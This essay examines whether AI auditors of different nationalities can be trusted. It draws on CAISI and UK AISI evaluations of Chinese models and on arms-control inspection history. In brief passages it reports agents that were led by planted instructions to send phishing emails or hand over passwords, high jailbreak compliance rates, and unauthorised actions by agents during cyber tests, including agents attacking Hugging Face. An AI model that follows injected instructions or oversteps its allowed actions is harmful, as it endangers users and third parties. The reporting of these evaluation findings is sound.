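The most direct way for a government to get an auditor's files is through the law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The United States has narrower powers, some of them under court supervision. For example, Section 702 of its Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel certain communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. An AI evaluator may never receive an order under laws like these, but such orders are usually secret, so a developer could not tell whether its auditor had received one. Information barriers like METR's keep secrets from colleagues and other clients, but would not stop a government that could lawfully demand the files.

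A government can also get information from an evaluator without compelling it. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The US government has since renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies on both evaluation methods and the evaluations themselves. There is good reason to involve those agencies, which employ many of the people who understand cyberweapons, but a Chinese company that showed the centre an unreleased model would have to assume that American intelligence might hear about it.

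Commercial interest is another way an auditor's nationality can affect trust. Under the same mandate, the centre is to defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for super intelligence. The centre therefore tests foreign products while promoting the domestic industry that competes with them. China has similar overlaps. The China Center for Information Industry Development is a member of CnAISDA, the Chinese safety network. It also coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the country's semiconductor association, and another of its arms serves the military industry, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

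Even an evaluator with no such ties has to decide what counts as a risk. Some Chinese institutions, like Western ones, test whether a model might help someone make dangerous chemicals, but they also test for answers that the government considers harmful to China's image. CAISI has tested whether models repeat the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. The same answer about Taiwan could pass a Chinese test and fail an American one, even if both evaluators marked it honestly. Being seen as impartial does not prevent this, because an auditor can treat both rivals' answers alike and still ask questions that only one of them is likely to fail.

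### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the first results came out on 30 September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model did better than DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.

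The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tested for agent hijacking by planting malicious instructions in simulated environments where AI agents were working. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow the instructions, for instance by sending phishing emails or handing over passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

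Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American AI dominating. A Chinese engineer could accept every number in the report and still notice that the official in charge of the evaluator openly favored one side.

CAISI also published reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in December 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. In July 2026 it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* and, with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

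| Chinese model | Published | Main US models in the comparison | Overall result | Political test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Similar to GPT-5, about eight months behind | No |
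| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier | No |
| Kimi K3 (cyber only) | July 2026 | The most cyber-capable closed US models | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 | No |

CAISI combines many test scores into one measure of progress, using a method from school examinations. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the difference between them determines the model's chance of solving the task. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, and Opus 4.6, which scored 999, about 76% of the time.

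The estimated gap between DeepSeek's V4 and American models depends heavily on the choice of tasks. DeepSeek reported that V4 was about as capable as two-month-old American models, while CAISI put the lag at eight months. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited it, or V4 may have been trained on some of the public questions. CAISI might also have built tests that happen to suit American models.

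The evidence mostly favours CAISI. It committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. V4 also trailed on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test with unpublished questions written by a separate foundation. But CAISI's own benchmark, PortBench, remains secret, which prevents cheating but also means DeepSeek cannot check whether the questions are fair. A foreign developer has more reason than a domestic one to object to this.

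Several details suggest that CAISI's technical staff tried to be fair. They ran Chinese models with the settings their developers recommend and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to rule out mistakes. For the mathematics tests they used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5 to 10% lower. They also published results that favored Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported in 2026 that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. These favorable findings are more credible because an American body published them.

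### What the comparisons leave open

GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers. For the safeguard tests, it used the American models as the public gets them, including any extra filters their developers had added. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results, especially on security and safeguards.

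It was therefore comparing a bare model with finished products. This is a sensible way to measure the danger of misuse, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway, as NIST (2026) points out in its summary. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building cyber exploits. But the comparison is weaker evidence of how carefully Z.ai runs its own service, and almost no evidence of what the company is training now. A rival deciding whether to pause would care more about those things.

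The political tests are harder to defend as safety findings. In the first report, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI calculated a "CCP alignment score", the average share of party talking points that a model agreed with. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. A test based on one party's talking points can detect only models that repeat them. A Chinese laboratory could compile misleading claims by American officials and would probably get the opposite ranking. Such results might well interest a government office choosing a chatbot, but they don't help anyone judge whether a model might escape its developer's control. Publishing the political results beside the hijacking figures made it easier to dismiss the whole report as propaganda.

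Some objections came from the West. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, accused NIST in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) of presenting the ordinary weaknesses of an open model as a security threat. He has a point about NIST's tone, but the 94% figure would still worry a user of any nationality.

Researchers outside government have estimated a gap of broadly similar size. Barry's data analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 matched the level that closed models had reached six or seven months before. CAISI had put GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. The two estimates concern different models and tests, but they give no sign that CAISI was scoring Chinese models unfairly low. Epoch is also American, so its agreement is better evidence against pressure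 from the US government than against a shared national outlook.

GLM-5.3 is the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of assessments. CAISI published its findings on the model on 17 September 2026, and Anthropic, a direct competitor of Z.ai, published its own twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. This may all be true, but it is also what Anthropic would like customers and legislators to believe, and Z.ai had no say in the tests. However, anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it, so Z.ai is better able to defend itself against an unfair report than a developer of closed models would be.

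### British testers in American companies

American companies let one foreign government, Britain's, examine their models closely. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they compared it with closed American models whose system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, were switched off. The public cannot access the models without those safeguards, so the developers must have cooperated. The relationship goes back at least to 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

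The British institute publishes unflattering facts about the developers that give it access. On 4 August 2026 it reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests. Both companies have kept working with it, even though it belongs to a foreign state. Its access has limits, however, as it could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

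The companies probably accept testing by UK AISI because Britain is not much of a rival. It shares intelligence with the United States, and the biggest AI laboratory in London, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. An Anthropic engineer has little reason to fear that UK AISI will pass a training method to a British competitor. If Britain had a state-backed frontier developer, the engineer might trust UK AISI less.

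The US-British alliance reassures Anthropic, but it gives a Chinese company a reason to refuse a British auditor. The two institutes produced the Kimi K3 report together, and it dealt with cyber capability, the subject on which their countries' intelligence services cooperate most closely. UK AISI has also run its own tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A second institute's signature gives readers some protection against mistakes or pressure in Washington, but it gives Beijing very little protection against a bias that London and Washington share.

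Chinese developers are also more exposed to foreign testing than American ones. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so American evaluators need no permission to examine them. The strongest American models are closed, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in mainland China. No American developer is known to have given a Chinese state body anything like the access UK AISI has. Chinese companies can fairly complain that a foreign government tests their models while Chinese evaluators cannot test the strongest American models in return.

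Chinese researchers have nevertheless tested American models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, assessed American and Chinese models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. It rated them on one scale of green, yellow and red zones and concluded that none had crossed a red line. This was closer to applying a common standard than to pitting American AI against an adversary's. But the laboratory also develops models, so an American company might see it as a competitor.

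### The Chinese argument

Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sets out the Chinese case against American evaluation in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong argues that American institutions write most of the standards, and write them for products that American firms build, and that outsiders cannot easily tell who judged a model safe for release. Dong also argues that decisions about who may use the most powerful models follow geopolitical camps more than safety records, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" are now used to protect favoured companies and make export controls respectable.

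Dong accepts that the dangers are real but argues that the same words are used both to describe them and to justify shutting out a competitor, so nobody abroad can tell which purpose they serve. Each side's distrust hardens the other's position. Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, and Washington takes little comfort from a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can verify.

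Dong proposes that cooperation begin before trust is rebuilt, the reverse of the usual advice. Scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere would agree on which capabilities to test and what evidence to require. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat, and use technical methods to confirm some facts without exposing a model's weights. Dong expects political disputes to continue, since the two sides would still argue over where to draw red lines and where the test data came from.

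CAISI's own record supports part of this. Its conclusions are easiest to accept on public benchmarks, because a Chinese laboratory can repeat the measurement, and hardest to accept on political narratives, because an American body chose the questions. Joint design has drawbacks that Dong does not discuss. If both governments helped write a test's questions, either could pass them to its own developers. They could avoid this by agreeing on the subjects and scoring rules and having someone else write the questions. The best tests of cyber or biological skills can also reveal what their writers know about carrying out attacks, so military experts on both sides might withhold their best questions.

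Dong also does not discuss whether Chinese evaluators have comparable interests, a question the structure of CnAISDA would lead an American company to ask. The network launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. Singer and colleagues describe its main job as representing China in international discussions. It does not test models itself, although several members do, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of those members' evaluations is sometimes unclear.

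Building a network meant the government didn't have to favor one of these institutions over the others. The government supports the network, but the exact relationship between them is unclear. The network's prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. Several of its experts have publicly expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI, so they might be sympathetic partners for evaluators abroad.

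They would be less convincing as auditors of Chinese companies. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, and Tsinghua researchers founded Z.ai. An American developer reading a clean Tsinghua report on a Z.ai model would have doubts much like a Chinese reader's doubts about CAISI. China would also face a practical difficulty if the two governments agreed to test each other's models. The United States could send an office with staff and published methods, but China would first have to decide which of its institutions to send, and it set up the network to avoid that choice.

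### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

China has let American officials inspect sensitive financial records before. A 2002 US law created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. For more than a decade China refused to give it full access to firms there, partly because the firms' papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, which had listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. Late that year Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row.

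About 200 Chinese companies stood to lose their American listings when US and Chinese regulators signed an agreement in August 2022. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, said the agreement gave it sole discretion over which firms and audits to inspect, full access to the audit papers and the right to interview staff. China's securities regulator said the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. With these differing accounts, each government could tell its own public that it had kept control.

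More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access for the first time. The following May it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined. The inspectors had evidently seen enough to criticise the audits, and China did not end the arrangement after they did so.

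China agreed under a threat that was large, specific and easy to lift. The papers also mattered less to national security than a frontier model might. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but their departure may also have put some of the most sensitive files beyond the inspectors' reach. AI developers have no obvious equivalent of a stock exchange in one country that lists companies from the other.

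The PCAOB inspections required less of China than a shared auditor would. Beijing only had to tolerate the PCAOB, since the people who had to believe its findings were American investors. Nobody expected Chinese inspectors to visit accounting firms in New York, and no Chinese company had to change its plans because of what the PCAOB found out about an American competitor. In a mutual pause, a Chinese developer would have to admit the auditor to its own offices and also believe the auditor's favorable findings about its American rival.

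### Huawei's evaluation centre

In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, to examine the security of the equipment it sold to British telephone networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and could read the company's source code. From 2014 a board supervised the work and reported every year. A senior British intelligence official chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Outside accountants checked whether Huawei was interfering with the centre.

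Despite Huawei's funding, the board's reports became steadily harsher. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. It described serious, systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. The centre could not reliably show that the code it had read was the code running in the equipment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of its signals intelligence agency, blamed these defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state was behind them.

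This was a good audit by the standards of the previous sections, but it settled very little. Huawei could cite the reports as proof of its openness while its critics cited the defects, and American officials kept warning that Beijing might one day order the company to help it spy or cause damage.

In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei a limited share of the country's 5G networks. In July it reversed the decision, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordering operators to remove existing equipment by 2027. The government made this change without any new discovery by the centre. Its stated reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to use different chips, whose security Britain could not vouch for.

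The reports could not end the dispute because the two sides were arguing about the future. Testers can find bad code in today's equipment, but they cannot show what a government will demand of a company in five years. Tests of an AI model that a company runs on its own servers have the same limit, because the company can change the model overnight. This is less of a problem with an open-weight model, because the downloaded file stays as it was when the evaluators tested it. A pause in training is also vulnerable, because a government that never signed the companies' agreement might order a rival to resume.

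### What surveys and experiments measure

Surveys show that people trust some countries' institutions more than others' on AI, although none of the best-known surveys covers auditors. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, conducted in the autumn of 2019, before the current race. It measured how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public's best interests. The researchers trusted scientific and international organisations more than most Western technology companies, and trusted national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook less.

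For *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries in the first half of 2025 whether they trusted different powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share across countries who did was 55% for their own government, 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A company might take this as a reason to look in Europe for an auditor that the public in many countries would tolerate, although Pew did not survey anyone in China, and regulating an industry is a different job from reporting truthfully on what a model can do.

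Members of the public also have much less at stake than a rival developer, and most have never read a technical report. A fairly simple experiment could test whether an auditor's nationality affects more expert readers. Researchers would give engineers and officials in both countries the same report on a rival's model, attribute it at random to CAISI, UK AISI, a Chinese institute or a body in a third country, and ask how likely they thought the rival was to be complying. No published experiment appears to have varied an AI auditor's nationality in this way.

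The nearest evidence comes from the Cold War. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked passers-by in the San Francisco area about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons, attributing the same plan to different sources. 90% thought it even-handed or good for the United States when it was attributed to President Reagan, 80% when it was attributed to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when it was attributed to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. An AI auditor's nationality might matter less than this, because experts can check the evidence in a report, whereas people can reasonably wonder why an opponent has proposed something. The result for the unnamed analysts is mildly encouraging for an auditor that belongs to neither side, at least with readers who do not know which country it comes from.

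### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to any inspections. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in name is small, but the two sides would have to agree on much harder definitions before an auditor could say whether either had broken a promise.

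An incident channel might still be useful. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese company during a failed test, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an early explanation could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But each government would be reporting on its own country's developers, and the other would have to decide how much to believe. Neither the channel nor the dialogue gives anyone the right to enter a data centre or test an unreleased model.

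American policy may also make it harder to find an auditor in a third country. Semafor, citing Reuters, reports that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in the AI competition and stay out of Beijing's framework. China would have less reason to trust an auditor based in a country that had sided with the United States.

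## Mixed national staffing

If every country's auditors look partial to one rival or the other, the rivals can try to staff an auditor with people of several nationalities. Arms control has produced four main ways to do this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, employs its own inspectors as international civil servants, who may not take instructions from any government. UNSCOM, the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, relied on secondment, in which a government lends an employee but remains the employer. Brazil and Argentina pair their inspectors in a joint agency called ABACC, so that each country examines the other. The 1953 Korean armistice assigned inspections to officers from states that had not fought in the war.

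| Design | Who hires | Who may object to a person | Who sees the raw data | Who signs the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International civil servants (IAEA) | The agency | The inspected state | Agency staff who need it | The agency's head |
| Seconded staff (UNSCOM) | The lending government, though the agency directs the work | The agency; an inspected state can only refuse entry | The agency, and sometimes the lender | The agency's head |
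| Paired inspectors (ABACC) | National institutions, which release people for missions | A commission with equal numbers from both states | A joint secretariat | The joint secretariat |
| Staff from neutral states (Korea) | The neutral governments | Each side, when it picks its neutrals | The teams and their commission | The commission's members together |

A team with many nationalities can still serve one side if a single government pays most of its members or handles most of its data.

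### A veto over each inspector

IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They work for the agency, but each needs a country's approval before inspecting there. The director general proposes an inspector, and the country has 30 days to accept or reject them. It can also object at any later time, and the director general must then propose someone else. If a country keeps refusing, the director general may take the matter to the 35-country Board of Governors, which oversees the agency.

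States have good reasons to want this veto, since an inspection can help a future attacker as well as expose cheating. A government can exclude an inspector it suspects of spying without having to prove the charge and possibly reveal its intelligence sources. The IAEA's standard agreement also forbids the agency from sharing what it learns with other states, and lets a government keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises.

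A state can use its veto over inspectors to undermine an inspection, as Iran did in September 2023 when it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors at once. The agency's head, Grossi (2023), protested the same day in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*. He wrote that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it, including experts with unique knowledge of enrichment. He conceded that the agreement formally permitted this.

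Iran's foreign ministry called its exclusion of IAEA inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Those four governments had just led a call for Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Dawn (2023) quotes a diplomat in Vienna saying Iran had removed every French and German member of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons. If that is right, Iran chose which inspectors to exclude by nationality rather than conduct.

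On 5 June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the decision. Iran answered the next day that its position "will remain as it is" (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2024). In November it offered to consider four other experienced inspectors, but the four Western governments doubted that this would make up for the lost expertise (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2024). The Board then passed another resolution on Iran, and in December Iran rejected the four inspectors (IAEA, 2025). But inspections continued, and that month Iran agreed to more frequent checks at its Fordow enrichment plant.

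War damaged inspections far more than the vetoes did. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant. Iran said in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep its data confidential. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA can no longer conclude that Iran has not diverted declared material.

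The 2023 episode is the more useful warning for a shared AI auditor, because Iran weakened the inspections without refusing any of them. A rival will also draw conclusions from a veto. In the earlier example, company A put the chance that B was complying at 0.6 and needed 0.8 before it would hold back. Suppose a cheating company is twice as likely as a complying one to object to the best inspectors. B's objection then lowers A's belief to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 2), or about 0.43. Even if the replacements are just as skilled, a clean report now raises A's belief to only 0.72, below the 0.8 it needs, compared with 0.84 without the objection. A complying company loses the same amount of trust even if it has a good reason to object.

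The Chemical Weapons Convention limits when a state can reject inspectors. A state can remove names from a standing list in advance, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from that team. An AI agreement could copy this rule, cap the number of people each developer may reject, and require replacements to have the same skills.

### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA, which handled the nuclear part, already employed people who understood enrichment. UNSCOM had nobody and had to ask governments for staff. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, governments seconded and paid almost all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors. Ewen Buchanan, an UNSCOM official,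 told the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that he got his job after UNSCOM asked the British Foreign Office to find somebody.

Borrowing staff let UNSCOM get its first team into Iraq within two months, and it later supervised the destruction of many chemical weapons. But a seconded inspector still has an employer at home, who may expect reports. In 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington until UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, stopped the practice.

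The worst abuse involved UNSCOM's cameras, according to Gellman (1999), who cited unnamed American officials and documents in The Washington Post. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites, many of them by video, and at first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, a chain of radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. The United States lent UNSCOM the technicians who built the relays. These technicians were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their forces. Aircraft and satellites had trouble picking up these signals.

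Washington told neither Ekeus nor his Australian successor, Richard Butler, about the intercepts, though the CIA informed their American deputy. UNSCOM gained nothing from them, since they mostly concerned ordinary troops. UNSCOM's leaders knew about a separate operation, in which scanners picked up Iraqi radio messages about hiding weapons from inspectors. But an American official told Gellman that the United States wanted its own access and did not want to rely on a multinational body.

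Ekeus doubted the story about the antennas because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed them. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not say whether it had told UNSCOM. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials had earlier described the information they received as a byproduct of the inspections. The story about the hidden antennas therefore rests on anonymous sources, but nobody disputes that the United States learned things through UNSCOM that served its own purposes.

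Even the official denial was not very reassuring. A senior American official said that everyone his government had placed on UNSCOM worked only for UNSCOM, but added that the government debriefed them afterwards, "of course". An information barrier that can stop an inspector from sending files home during a mission can't easily stop the inspector's own employer from asking questions afterwards.

The Arms Control Association wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The reports included a claim that information from UNSCOM's work had helped the United States choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998, after which Iraq refused to let inspectors back in. Both sides seem to have been right in their accusations. Iraq had said for years that UNSCOM was a cover for spies, and UNSCOM had said that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes.

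A shared AI auditor would be tempted to borrow staff in the same way, since developers employ most of the people it needs. Borrowed experts might take secrets back to their employers, and they might also build the auditor's tools, as the American technicians built UNSCOM's relays. If OpenAI's engineers wrote the software that monitored Anthropic's data centres, Anthropic would want its own people, or someone it trusted, to read every line.

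### A new employer for the inspectors

A UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. The UN now hired headquarters staff on long-term contracts and called up inspectors on short-term ones from a roster of people it had trained. UNMOVIC also separated the staff who planned inspections from those who analysed the results.

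Blix widened the range of nationalities as well. According to the Mail & Guardian, his team of 270 came from 44 countries, about three times as many as UNSCOM's, and only a quarter had worked for UNSCOM. The team included 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons. Anyone who spied would be dismissed immediately. Blix accepted intelligence tips from governments but insisted that they get none of UNMOVIC's findings in exchange.

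UNMOVIC gave up some experience to be independent. The people who knew Iraq's weapons programmes best had learned about them at UNSCOM. The Washington Institute reported that some Security Council members pressed Blix not to assign experienced inspectors, and that he had to resist them. UNMOVIC would have lost knowledge by excluding these inspectors and credibility by using them.

The reform restored trust only in part. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when it was threatened with invasion. By late January 2003 the inspectors had made about 300 visits, and Blix reported that Iraq had given access to every site, promptly in all cases but one. That month Saddam Hussein accused the inspectors of intelligence work. The American government did not accept that finding no weapons meant there were none, and it invaded in March. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles.

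UNMOVIC's contracts removed a good reason for Iraq to distrust the inspectors, but they could not change Iraq's fears about the United States or U.S. beliefs about Iraq. UNMOVIC's written history concludes that an inspection agency must be independent and be seen as independent. It also lists unity among the permanent members of the Security Council as a prerequisite, which no hiring policy could have created.

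### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

ABACC openly uses inspectors with national loyalties. The Argentine and Brazilian governments propose candidates, most of whom work for national nuclear institutions, and a commission with two members from each country approves the list. Argentines then inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. They measure nuclear material, check seals and compare the results with each plant's declared stock. During a mission they answer to ABACC's secretariat in Rio de Janeiro, whose two senior posts alternate between the countries.

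This applies a result from the earlier example, in which a clean report was most convincing when it came from an auditor who wanted to find a violation. Argentine officials don't have to worry that the inspectors in Brazil were too friendly to Brazil. In that example, such an auditor also had a high rate of false accusations. ABACC's joint secretariat helps prevent these because a Brazilian and an Argentine both review the inspectors' findings. But the commission can split two against two. A country that believes the other has seriously broken the agreement can suspend or end it and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

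The two countries had been improving relations for more than a decade before they let each other's inspectors in:

- In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 they agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy.
- Argentina announced in 1983 that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium, and Brazil made a similar announcement in 1987. Each warned the other's president beforehand.
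- Civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985.
- In 1987 and 1988 the two presidents toured each other's enrichment plants.
- In 1990 they agreed on a common system of nuclear accounting, and in 1991 they founded ABACC to run it.

Most of the trust therefore existed before the inspections, which did more to preserve it than to create it. It also helped that the two programmes were at similar stages, that neither country expected the other to attack, and that both wanted to resist foreign pressure to accept stricter international controls. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors could learn very little that would make it safer for either country to betray the other.

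Outsiders worried that Brazil and Argentina, as friendly neighbours, might cover for each other. Since 1994 the IAEA has also inspected both countries under a four-party agreement and draws its own conclusions. Despite the friendship, Brazil still protected commercial secrets. It kept the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and in 2004 it agreed with the IAEA on checks that did not expose the whole machine.

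Two American developers resemble Argentina and Brazil more closely than the United States and China do. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's public models, while Washington and Beijing have only begun to talk. The two companies also share a government and many of the same fears about the technology. A joint secretariat could draw staff from both companies without giving either one the other's raw data. But a training run's secrets are worth far more to a competitor than an Argentine reactor's stock records are to Brazil. The public would also need an outside body like the IAEA to make sure the companies were not excusing each other.

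### Neutral states

The Korean armistice defined neutral nations as those whose forces had not fought in the war. For the commission that would monitor the armistice, the UN side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the Communist side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. Their officers were supposed to watch ports and check that neither side brought in additional troops or new kinds of weapons. With two members favoring each side, the commission often could not agree on what had happened. American commanders accused the Polish and Czechoslovak officers of obstructing inspections in the North and spying in the South, and in 1956 the UN Command expelled the inspection teams from South Korean ports.

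The armistice let each side nominate its own neutrals, which produced a commission as divided as the rivals. AI developers could avoid this by requiring that both sides accept every member. That would leave fewer countries to choose from, and those countries would probably have no leading AI developer and so few people who had worked on a frontier model.

### What the AI institutes have tested together

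Governments have begun to test AI models jointly, though so far without China. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its participants all work for a national institute or the EU, so the network has no inspectors of its own.

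In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and on performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Two honest institutes might therefore report different scores for the same model, and a suspicious developer could mistake the difference for national bias.

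Singapore led a second exercise, which tested one French and one American model in ten languages, including Mandarin. The institutes used more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as crime, privacy and jailbreaks. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes had an AI model grade the answers, and found that people still needed to check its grades. A third exercise, in 2025, tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. It focused on how to run such tests reliably rather than on ranking models.

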